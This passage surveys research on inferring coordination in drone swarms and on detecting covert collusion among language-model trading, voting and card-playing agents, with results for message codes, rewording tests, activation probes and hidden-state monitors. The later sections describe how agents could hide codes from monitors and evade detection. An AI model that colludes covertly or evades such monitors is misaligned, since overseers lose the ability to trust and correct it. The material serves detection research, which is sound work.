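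A network of this kind can assign only the tactics it has learned, so a swarm that used a fifth tactic would still receive one of the four labels. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested a milder version of this problem in *AeroIntent*, using single simulated drones. They wrote 22 flight programs for five purposes, such as reconnaissance and attack, and tested their models on programs that were absent from the training data, so the models had to recognize familiar purposes from new flight patterns.

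Their best model, which used a camera image as well as radar tracks, identified the purpose 72 per cent of the time. The best model that used tracks alone had an average F1 score about 8 points lower. The task differs too much from Peltier and colleagues' for a direct comparison with their 97 per cent, but the result suggests that a classifier's accuracy on familiar tactics is a poor guide to how well it would do against a swarm that moves in new ways.

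### What the communication label means

In Peltier and colleagues' simulation, a single rule assigns all the targets, and the attackers send no messages. The researchers still call this attribute "communication" because swarms that can communicate typically divide up their targets.

But they note that attackers could also follow the rule without communicating if each had perfect knowledge of the scene. In the line example, suppose A and B can both see all four positions and use the same rule. Each works out that B should take the defender at 2 and A the defender at 5. Their tracks would be identical to those of two attackers that had agreed on their targets by radio.

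A central planner could also divide the targets. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026) simulates a defense in which such a planner assigns drones to intruders. In one version, the planner sends each drone to the nearest intruder. In another, it scores each possible assignment, adding 1 point for the first drone sent to an intruder and only 0.1 for the second, then subtracting up to 0.25 points per drone depending on the distance to its target. With drones at positions 0 and 1 on a line and intruders at 2 and 5, sending both drones to the intruder at 2 scores 0.95, while sending one to each intruder scores 1.7. The drones would therefore split up without exchanging messages.

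The label can also be wrong in the other direction. Attackers in constant radio contact would be labeled non-communicating if they had all agreed to target the nearest defender. The classifier detects one form of coordination, the division of targets, and cannot identify how the attackers arranged it.

More accurate tracks would not solve this problem. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) imagine an observer who comes across six objects moving around a circle, evenly spaced and at the same speed. There are several possible explanations:

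- The objects are parts of one rigid body, like the seats on a merry-go-round.
- Something in the environment, such as a current, carries them all round without any interaction between them.
- Each has a simple sensor and turns one way when it detects another object ahead and the other way when it does not.
- Each runs a controller designed to keep it evenly spaced from its neighbours.

The tracks are the same in every case. Vega and Nowzari conclude that an observer also needs information about the agents' hidden states, such as what they sense and how they respond.

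Researchers can still learn a good deal from a swarm's tracks without knowing what medium its members use to coordinate. *Collective Behavior Clone with Visual Attention via Neural Interaction Graph Prediction* (2025) estimates from a swarm's trajectories which members interact, then trains robots to reproduce the group's behaviour. The robots rely on vision and have no wireless link. They can move much like the original swarm without coordinating in the same way.

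A defender who jammed the radio of a swarm labelled "communicating" would not stop the drones from dividing their targets if they did so by sight. To find out which medium the drones use, the defender would have to interfere with the radio or with their view of one another and see whether they still divided the targets, much as an experimenter removes a team's messages in a simulator.

### Provoking a revealing response

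Watching a swarm reveals little about its tactic if all the possible tactics lead to the same movements. Suppose attacker A is at 0 and attacker B is at 10, with defenders at 1 and 12. Under both Greedy and Auction, A goes to 1 and B goes to 12, so even perfect tracks carry 0 bits about which tactic the attackers are using.

If the second defender hovers at 20 instead, B is 9 units from the defender at 1 and 10 units from the one at 20. Under Greedy, B turns left towards the nearer defender. Under Auction, A takes that defender and B turns right. If the two tactics were equally likely beforehand, B's first move now gives the defenders 1 bit of information about which tactic is in use. They gained it by choosing a position in which the tactics lead to different moves.

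In their follow-up, Peltier and colleagues tested five patterns of defender movement. The attackers' tactics were hardest to infer when the defenders flew straight at them, which the researchers attribute to the attackers having little need to manoeuvre. The formula for δ suggests another reason. When a defender flies directly towards an attacker, β and δ are both zero, so pursuit and proportional navigation produce the same heading. A network trained on all five patterns was more than 90 per cent accurate on each of the other four patterns.

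Peltier and colleagues then had a computer search for more revealing movements. Starting with a set of paths for the defenders, the procedure works as follows:

1. Simulate how the attackers would respond to those paths under each of the four tactics.
2. Give each set of attacker tracks to the trained network and record the probability it assigns to the correct tactic.
3. Add the four probabilities.
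4. Adjust the defenders' paths to raise the total, within limits on speed, acceleration, spacing and the area where they may fly.

The highest possible total is 400, with probabilities in per cent. A network that always gave every tactic a probability of 25 per cent would score 100. The best total in the experiments was 399, from a network trained on data from 200,000 simulated engagements.

They also used the total to find how many defenders were necessary. If the total is at least 390, the network gives the correct tactic a probability of at least 90 per cent whichever tactic the attackers use, because the other three probabilities cannot add up to more than 300. The operator can therefore look for the smallest group of defenders that reaches 390. Even without optimised paths, a network trained on varying numbers of defenders was 75 to 94 per cent accurate when only two to five defenders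 faced ten attackers.

The 399 comes from a single simulated starting arrangement, so it does not show how often such movements would work. The search also requires a simulator that can predict the attackers' response to any path, so the defenders must already know all the possible tactics. The search tailors the paths to one network, and Peltier and colleagues leave to future work whether the same paths would help another network.

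Provocation works only if the attackers respond to the defenders. The intruders in Allen's simulations ignore the defenders' positions, so moving the defenders would reveal nothing about how the intruders choose their course.

### Finding a hidden leader

In *On Swarm Leader Identification using Probing Policies*, Bachoumas and Artemiadis (2025) used provocation to find a simulated swarm's leader. The leader knew the destination and influenced the other agents more than they influenced one another. A separate robot, the prober, moved among the agents and pushed nearby ones away. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with more reward for time spent near the leader. In testing, the prober received no reward, and a statistical model estimated which agent was the leader from how often the prober had interacted with each one.

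The prober trained with swarms of 15. In 1,000 trials with 19 agents, it identified the leader 75.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for a random guess. When the swarm could move faster than the prober, the figure was 70.7 per cent. Bachoumas and Artemiadis also tested the prober with seven real ground robots and describe two runs in which it found the leader. In one, it lost track of two followers partway through, and the estimated probability for the true leader fell from 93 to about 41 per cent and then recovered.

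They argue that provoking a swarm is more effective than watching it, but they compared their prober only with probers that used other network designs, so it is unclear how much a passive observer could have learned from the same swarms. Peltier and colleagues' results are better evidence that provocation works, because the same network evaluated the attackers' responses to both the original and the optimised paths.

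### An outside observer and an internal auditor

A swarm's owner can find its leader more easily than someone who has only the tracks, because the owner can change one drone's waypoints at a time in a simulator, as with Choi and colleagues' lidar swarm. The owner has similar advantages in answering other questions about coordination.

| Question | Outside observer | Auditor of one's own swarm |
|---|---|---|
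| Do the agents divide their targets? | Classify their tracks or provoke a response | Move one target in a simulation and rerun the policies |
| Do they use radio or sight? | Interfere with one and watch for a change | Remove messages or hide the agents from one another in a simulation |
| Is there a leader? | Send in a prober | Change one agent's instructions and rerun |
| Is the tactic a new one? | The classifier may give it a familiar label | Run the policies to collect examples of it |

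An outside observer sees each engagement only once and cannot know what A would have done if a defender had been somewhere else. The auditor can find out by rerunning the simulation with the same random numbers and moving only that defender. The observer would have to compare separate engagements, in which other conditions may also have changed and affected several attackers at once.

The outsider can make up for some of this with a classifier, but must first guess which tactics to train it on. Training can also produce swarms whose motion misleads a classifier, as in the work on hidden leaders that Bachoumas and Artemiadis cite. They suggest that owners use the prober to look for such weaknesses in their own swarms before an opponent does.

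The auditor's tests are only as accurate as the simulator, and they apply to the real swarm only if it runs the same policies. Real tracks can help check both. An auditor could train a classifier on simulated flights and apply it to real tracks. If the simulated drones divide their targets and the real ones do not, the simulator is inaccurate, the drones are running different policies, or something in the field is interfering with their coordination.

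A learned swarm also has no built-in "communication" attribute to use as a label, so the auditor would have to create labelled examples by running the policies with the message channel on and off. If the two sets of tracks were indistinguishable, the messages would have no visible effect on how the agents moved.

An auditor learns most from tracks by comparing them with the message log. Suppose the drones searching the moor almost never cover the same ground twice, but none of their reports mentions who will search where. Together, the tracks and the log show that the drones divided the moor without arranging it in plain words. The auditor can then check whether they watched one another, read the shared map, gave their reports a second meaning or learned fixed roles in training.

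## Detecting a private code among trading agents

If the drones divided the moor by giving their reports a second meaning, an auditor might not be able to discover it by reading the reports, because some codes can't be detected however many messages are read. Researchers have studied this problem mostly with language models that trade, vote or play cards, where some agents can gain by coordinating against the rest.

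### Why reading the messages can fail

Suppose seller A posts a remark about the market every hour, and each remark begins with S or L, with equal probability. A has told seller B that S means "keep your price" and L means "lower it". In another market, a seller with no such arrangement makes the same remarks, with the same letters equally often. A monitor that reads a remark beginning with S cannot tell which market it came from. By Bayes' rule, a message z changes the odds of a code by the factor

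P(z | code) / P(z | no code),

which is 1 for every message here. Reading more messages doesn't help if every sequence of them is also equally likely in both markets.

The same reasoning gives a limit for codes that are slightly less well hidden. Researchers often score a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen guilty case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. According to Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, a monitor that sees only the messages can score at most

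½ + √(ε/2),

where ε is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between coded and innocent messages, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If ε is 0.02, the limit is 0.6. If ε is zero, no monitor can beat guessing. Language models can reach zero when two agents share a secret, so the limit applies to codes that could really exist. Sokota and colleagues' senders used a similar principle when they kept the overall frequencies of their actions unchanged.

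Many codes are clumsier than this one, and a careful reader may catch them. But even a perfect code is useless unless B acts differently after an S than after an L. The limit covers only the messages, so an overseer can look for evidence in B's actions.

### The causal influence of communication

Lowe and colleagues turned their test for positive listening into a measure that they call the causal influence of communication. For one situation o, it is

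Σₘ p(m|o) Σₐ p(a|m,o) log₂ [p(a|m,o) / p(a|o)],

where p(m|o) is the probability that the speaker sends message m, p(a|m,o) is the probability that the listener takes action a after receiving m, and p(a|o) is the listener's average behaviour over all the messages it might have received. The result is the mutual information between message and action within that situation, and the final score is its average over many situations.

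The analyst obtains these probabilities by giving B's policy each message in turn while keeping everything else the same. The influence is zero if B ignores the messages, and 1 bit if two equally likely messages always lead B to opposite choices.

Replacing an agent's whole message and measuring how another agent's behavior changes cannot distinguish a private code from plain speech. If agent A announces that it will lower its price and agent B then lowers its own, B is responding to the message, but anyone else who read it might do the same. Replacing the message changes both its wording and its meaning, so the result doesn't show which of them B responded to.

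### Rewording a message for two listeners

Denamganaï's test changes only the wording, and compares B with a listener that does not know the code. It uses records of what each agent received and works as follows:

1. Find a moment when B received a message from A before setting its price.
2. Have a language model reword the message without changing its meaning.
3. Replay the moment to B several times with the original message and several times with the reworded one, and compare B's choices.
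4. Do the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of B's model that has B's role and the public history of the market but not B's private instructions or notes.

For either listener L, the response to wording is the average over many such moments of

½ Σₐ |p_L(a | original) − p_L(a | reworded)|.

This is the total variation distance between the two sets of choices. It is 0 if they match and 1 if they have no choice in common. The test's result is the partner's response minus the outsider's:

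gap = response of B − response of the outsider.

Denamganaï uses this distance instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence because there are only five replies to each version. If a listener happened to choose an action after one version and never after the other, the divergence could be infinite.

Suppose that B keeps its price in all five replays of the original message. After the rewording, it keeps its price once and lowers it four times. The distance is ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. Some of this could be chance, so the analyst replays the original message five more times. B now keeps its price four times and lowers it once, which differs from the first set by 0.2. Subtracting this leaves a response of 0.6. The outsider's choices differ by 0.2 after the rewording and by 0.2 between the two sets of original replays, so its response is 0. The gap between the two responses is 0.6, which suggests that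 B got information from the wording that the outsider didn't.

Without the subtraction, an agent that behaves more randomly would appear more responsive to messages. The analyst needs the logged prompts and a way to rerun the model, but doesn't have to decode the messages or inspect the model's internals.

### Fifty simulated markets

Denamganaï tested the method in a double auction, in which sellers post asking prices and buyers post bids. Each market had three sellers and three buyers and lasted ten hours. Each lot was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer. Sellers could post one message an hour, which the other sellers read at the start of the next hour. One language model, DeepSeek v4-flash, played every agent.

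Each of the five conditions had ten markets. In four conditions, sellers A and B had a bonus that depended on their combined profit, and in two of those four they were also given the code with S and L. A's messages came from a script of eight short remarks, each with one version beginning with S and another beginning with L. In two conditions, A also said in plain words what it would do with its price. When the sellers also had the code, these words agreed with the letter in some hours and contradicted it in others.

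Denamganaï replayed 40 moments for each row of the table. The last two columns give the number of markets out of ten in which another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, reported collusion after reading either A's messages or every seller's messages. The last two rows come from the same ten markets.

| Condition | Gap (95% interval) | Flagged from A's messages | Flagged from all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
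| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 | 9 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 | 10 |
| Shared bonus, A states its intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 | 10 |
| Code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 | 6 |
| Code, stated intention agrees | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 | 9 |
| Code, stated intention contradicts it | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 0 | 9 |

The test separated the markets with a code from those without one. In an initial comparison, with a slightly different outsider, the partner's response to rewording was 0.615 and the outsider's was 0.000, so the gap came entirely from the partner. A's plain words weakened the code's influence on B. In the original markets, B followed the letter in 34 of 46 hours when A's stated intention agreed with it, and in 25 of 44 when it did not.

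Both ways of monitoring the messages failed. The model that read only A's messages reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets, even when A announced, "Sticking with my ask this hour". In the markets with a shared bonus and neutral messages, A's remarks came from the same script whether or not A was using the code, so reading them could not have revealed the code.

The model that read every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten markets in which nobody had instructions to collude, but only six of the ten with the code alone. It never named A and B as the pair. Denamganaï attributes the false alarms to the other sellers, who talked openly about price floors. However, "no collusion" here refers to the agents' instructions. A competition authority might well investigate sellers who discussed a price floor, so some of these alarms may have been more reasonable than they look from the count.

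This is one preprint by a single author, and the experiment's conditions favored the test. A followed a script, so the experiment shows that the test can detect a partner using a code, but not that a language model would invent such a code or keep it secret. The code was also easy to destroy, since rewording changed the first letter in 236 of 240 cases.

There is only weak evidence that the outsider paid attention to the messages. Where A stated its intention, Denamganaï compared the outsider's response to the actual message with its average response to other messages A might have sent. The difference was 0.052, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.104. An outsider that ignored every message would also show no response to rewording, so the test could mistake a partner that was merely more attentive for one with a code. For that to happen, the partner would still have to react to rewording that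 left the meaning unchanged, which it hardly did in the markets without a code.

The outsider also set higher prices than B. In 89 per cent of replays of the original message, it asked for more than B had asked for in the previous hour. A listener that nearly always makes the same choice can't show much response to a message. Denamganaï therefore repeated the analysis, comparing each listener's price with its own usual price, and the gaps with a code were still between 0.39 and 0.64.

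### Codes that survive rewording

A could also use the *choice* of remark as a code. If all eight remarks and both letters are equally common, one message can carry 4 bits, 3 through the choice of remark and 1 through the letter. A perfect rewording removes the letter but preserves the meaning of the remark, so up to 3 bits remain. B would respond the same way to the original and the reworded message, and the gap would be zero. Hat coding in Hanabi would also go undetected, because the code depends on which cards a hint points out, and rewording "these are your blue cards" doesn't change that.

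The test would also miss a convention that depends on earlier messages, because it changes only the latest one. It could fail, too, if the convention is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because the outsider is a copy of the same model and would decode the messages as well as the partner does. Denamganaï proposes also comparing the partner with an outsider that runs on a different company's model. A larger gap would suggest that the original outsider had shared the convention.

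Colluders that expect the test could check where their messages come from and refuse to act on altered ones. The agents on the July 2026 message board had already begun signing their posts, though to prevent mistaken identity. Denamganaï's sellers did not know about the test, so the results don't show how it would perform against agents that did.

### Collusion without messages

Sellers may not need a code to keep prices high. Suppose two sellers can get lots for 80 and both ask 95. If they split the sales equally, each makes an average profit of 7.50 per lot traded. A seller that cuts its price to 94 can take every sale and make 14 per lot, but only until the other responds. If they then undercut each other down to 81, each makes an average of 0.50 per lot traded. Sellers that see each other's prices can therefore learn to leave them high. This is implicit communication, because each seller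 can see what the other is doing from its prices.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which reinforcement learners and language models settled on prices above the competitive level. The language models did so without instructions to collude. The paper counts agents as colluding only if they have communicated, but it treats observing one another's past actions as a form of communication.

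In Denamganaï's markets with a shared bonus and neutral messages, the partner-outsider test found nothing, as one would expect. The paper doesn't compare prices across the conditions, so it is unclear how much the bonus changed what A and B did. These markets show that the test doesn't react to a shared incentive, but not how much harm it could miss.

A detector for this kind of collusion has to look at actions. Denamganaï cites an approach by Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022) that uses mutual information between agents' joint actions. It needs only a record of actions, not the agents' messages, prompts or internal workings, and could in principle detect two sellers whose prices move together.

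But the sellers' prices may also move together because both respond to the same buyers, so the analyst would have to hold the buyers' offers fixed, as with the prey in the pursuit games. Sellers that are still learning could also cause false alarms, like the ones Papadopoulos and Psannis found between agents that had never met. High mutual information between two sellers is therefore a reason to investigate them, but it is weak evidence of collusion unless a comparison rules out these other causes.

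### Detectors that read internal activations

Agents whose messages look innocent still have to compute how to act on them. Rose and colleagues used activations, the numbers that a neural network calculates between its input and its output, to detect collusion among language-model agents. They did this in NARCBench, a set of tests with groups of four agents.

In the main test, the agents form a committee and vote between two options. In half of the 100 runs, two of them first use a private channel to arrange the outcome. Rose and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones. The probe finds a direction d in the space of activations and gives each agent the score

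s = z · d,

where z is the agent's activations. The researchers then combined the four scores in several ways. One method takes the highest. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest, so scores of 3.1, 2.7, 0.4 and 0.2 give 2.9 − 0.3 = 2.6. Four equally high scores would give zero by the second method but could still raise an alarm by the first. No method was best on every task.

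In a second test, one blackjack player counted cards and signalled the count through ordinary table talk, and another used the count to set bets. The agents invented a new code for each of the 20 colluding runs. Probes trained only on the committee test reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 with the best method for each of four models. Without examples, language models that read only the transcripts could not tell which runs were colluding. Given examples from the committee test, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of the 20 colluding runs.

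The probes were trained on agents instructed to collude, so they may partly detect the effect of those instructions. Rose and colleagues also applied them to other researchers' experiments, where collusion had emerged without instructions. In one experiment, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. The probes detected some of the collusion in these experiments, but did less well than on NARCBench.

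Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, avoid the need for labelled examples. They use a technique that translates a language model's activations into words the model is disposed to say, and look for concepts that two agents share more with each other than with everyone else. For a concept c, let zᵢ be the share of agent i's translated activations that c accounts for. Two agents' overlap is gᵢⱼ = √(zᵢzⱼ), and the pair's score on that concept is

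gᵢⱼ − (average overlap of i or j with the other agents),

or zero if this is negative. Suppose "signal" accounts for 4 per cent of A's activations, 9 per cent of B's and 1 per cent of both C's and D's. A and B overlap by 0.06. Their overlaps with C and D average 0.025, so the pair scores 0.035. The detector, called J-PACT, averages such scores over concepts, layers of the network and turns of the conversation, and takes the highest-scoring pair.

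J-PACT reached an average AUROC of 0.921 on the committees and 0.991 on blackjack. Its committee score rose from 0.78 after one round of discussion to 0.92 after three. When it raised an alarm, it nearly always split the four agents into the right two pairs, but it could not identify which pair was colluding. With four agents, each pair's only outsiders are the other pair, so J-PACT subtracts the same average from both pairs' overlaps. The honest pair then scores higher if its members happen to share more.

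In a third NARCBench test, the agents had different jobs, such as writing code and reviewing it. J-PACT scored 0.519, about the same as guessing. Honest agents with similar jobs share concepts too, and J-PACT had only one observation of each agent. The probes also did worse on this test, scoring 0.729.

Molinari and Bettineschi also intervened inside one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to check that the blackjack receiver was using the concepts they had found. When they swapped "hot" and "negative", two of the labels for the card count, in the receiver's activations, it read 57 per cent of the negative hands as hot, up from 2 per cent. Swapping random words had no such effect. The swap changed the receiver's interpretation while the message stayed the same, which is good evidence of listening.

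### When agents exchange hidden states

Some systems let language models pass activations directly to one another, which saves time but leaves no text to read. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, built a monitor for this kind of channel. They tested it in a simulated auction in which some bidders colluded to keep bids low. The monitor applies three checks in order:

1. Is the hidden state unusual compared with those in normal communication?
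2. Does it change the receiver's bid, compared with a matched run in which the channel was blocked or carried a normal state?
3. Does it contain internal features that are rare or absent in normal communication?

The second check is a form of the listening test. If p is the receiver's distribution of bids with the suspect state and q is its distribution in the matched run, the score is

max(0, E_q[bid] − E_p[bid]) + 5 · KL(p‖q).

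The first term rises when the suspect state lowers the average bid. The second responds to any change in the distribution of bids, even if the average stays the same.

The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.993 when both agents used the same family of models and 0.854 when they used different families. These figures combine collusion through hidden states with open collusion in text. A separate test with up to 100 bidders counted only collusion through hidden states. In that test, the second check, which compares each bid with a matched run, scored 1.000 by itself, while the first scored between 0.500 and 0.667. The second check therefore accounted for most of the monitor's performance, and an overseer who could not run it should expect weaker results.

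The attack was also simple. It used one fixed code that the researchers had optimised in advance, and the receiver had instructions to look for an intention in the hidden state. A real pair of agents might develop a less uniform code. A high monitor score also does not show that the collusion did much harm. With Vicuna-7B, the monitor scored 0.994 although collusion cost the auctioneer only 0.62 credits, compared with 11 to 12 credits for the other model families.

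### Access, accuracy and false alarms

The table compares the four detectors that use information beyond the messages. The figures for probes and J-PACT are Molinari and Bettineschi's averages over four models.

| Detector | What the overseer needs | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner-outsider test | Logged prompts and a way to rerun the model | Market with a first-letter code | Gap of 0.48 to 0.59 with the code, −0.10 to −0.01 without |
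| NARCBench probes | Every agent's activations and labelled examples of collusion | Committees | AUROC 0.993 |
| | | Blackjack | 0.999 |
| | | Agents with different jobs | 0.729 |
| J-PACT | Every agent's activations, one shared model, similar roles and several turns | Committees | AUROC 0.921 |
| | | Blackjack | 0.991 |
| | | Agents with different jobs | 0.519 |
| Hidden-state monitor | The states that agents exchange, examples of normal ones and matched control runs | Auction, same model family | AUROC 0.993 |
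| | | Auction, different families | 0.854 |

The first row cannot be compared directly with the others, because the gap is a difference in behaviour and AUROC measures ranking. A detector with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms if collusion is rare. If one run in 1,000 involves collusion, a detector that catches every such run but flags 1 per cent of honest ones will raise about ten false alarms for each true one.

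Checking the same agents repeatedly creates more chances for a false alarm. Rose and colleagues recommend a method that accounts for this. In its simplest form, the overseer starts with the number 1 and, after each round, multiplies it by how many times more likely that round's reading would be with collusion than without. The overseer raises the alarm if the product reaches 20. If nobody is colluding, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5 per cent, however long the overseer keeps watching. This guarantee depends on knowing how honest agents behave.

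All four detectors also need access that competing firms are unlikely to give one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organisation controls every agent from shared platforms and the open internet, where no single organisation does. A company could replay its own agents' prompts or read their activations. On a shared platform, the operator might be able to require such access as a condition of entry. On the open internet, an overseer may see only the agents' public messages and actions.

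### Which detectors could work on a drone swarm

None of these detection studies involved drones, so we can only infer how their methods would perform on a swarm's learned policies. The causal influence of communication looks like the most suitable measure. Lowe and colleagues developed it for policies trained by reinforcement learning, and an overseer who has the drones' policies and a simulator could apply it to movements as well as messages. A drone's turn may affect several teammates over many time steps, and trying every possible turn would take too long. Lowe and colleagues suggest trying only a sample of likely messages and measuring their effects on nearby agents for a limited time, though they did not test this. The result would show which drones influence which others, but the overseer would still have to decide whether that influence was legitimate.

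The hidden-state monitor could suit swarms whose messages are lists of numbers, such as the 64 numbers the scout sent in *Latent Telepathy*. The overseer could collect normal messages from flights in which the drones behaved as intended, then rerun suspicious moments with the message blocked or replaced. It would have to compare suspicious messages with normal ones from similar terrain and weather, since a message about an unusual place may look unusual even when nothing is wrong.

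The partner-outsider test would need more adaptation for drones, because a turn has no wording to change. The overseer could keep drone A's final course and change only how sharply it banks. If B changed its search in response but an outsider did not, the sharpness of the turn probably had a private meaning. The outsider could be a drone from a separate training run, as in cross-play. A fresh copy of B's policy would be a poor choice, since it would have learned the same convention. Honest teams also develop private conventions, so a large gap between B's response and the outsider's would be weaker evidence of collusion among drones that learned together than among sellers who are supposed to compete.

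The overseer could use probes because the drones' policies are also neural networks. It would have to produce labelled examples, perhaps by training some teams with a reward for falsely reporting ground as clear. Since probes trained on instructed collusion only partly detected collusion that emerged without instruction, they might also miss a form of false reporting that the overseer had not thought to train. J-PACT would not work directly, because it translates activations into words and a flight controller usually has no vocabulary. The overseer could still apply its comparison of pairs to the raw activations, but two drones flying over the same bog would have similar activations even if they were not colluding.

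An outsider with only radar tracks could not use any of these methods. They could only measure the mutual information between the drones' movements, which could also come from the ground, the wind or whatever the drones were searching for.
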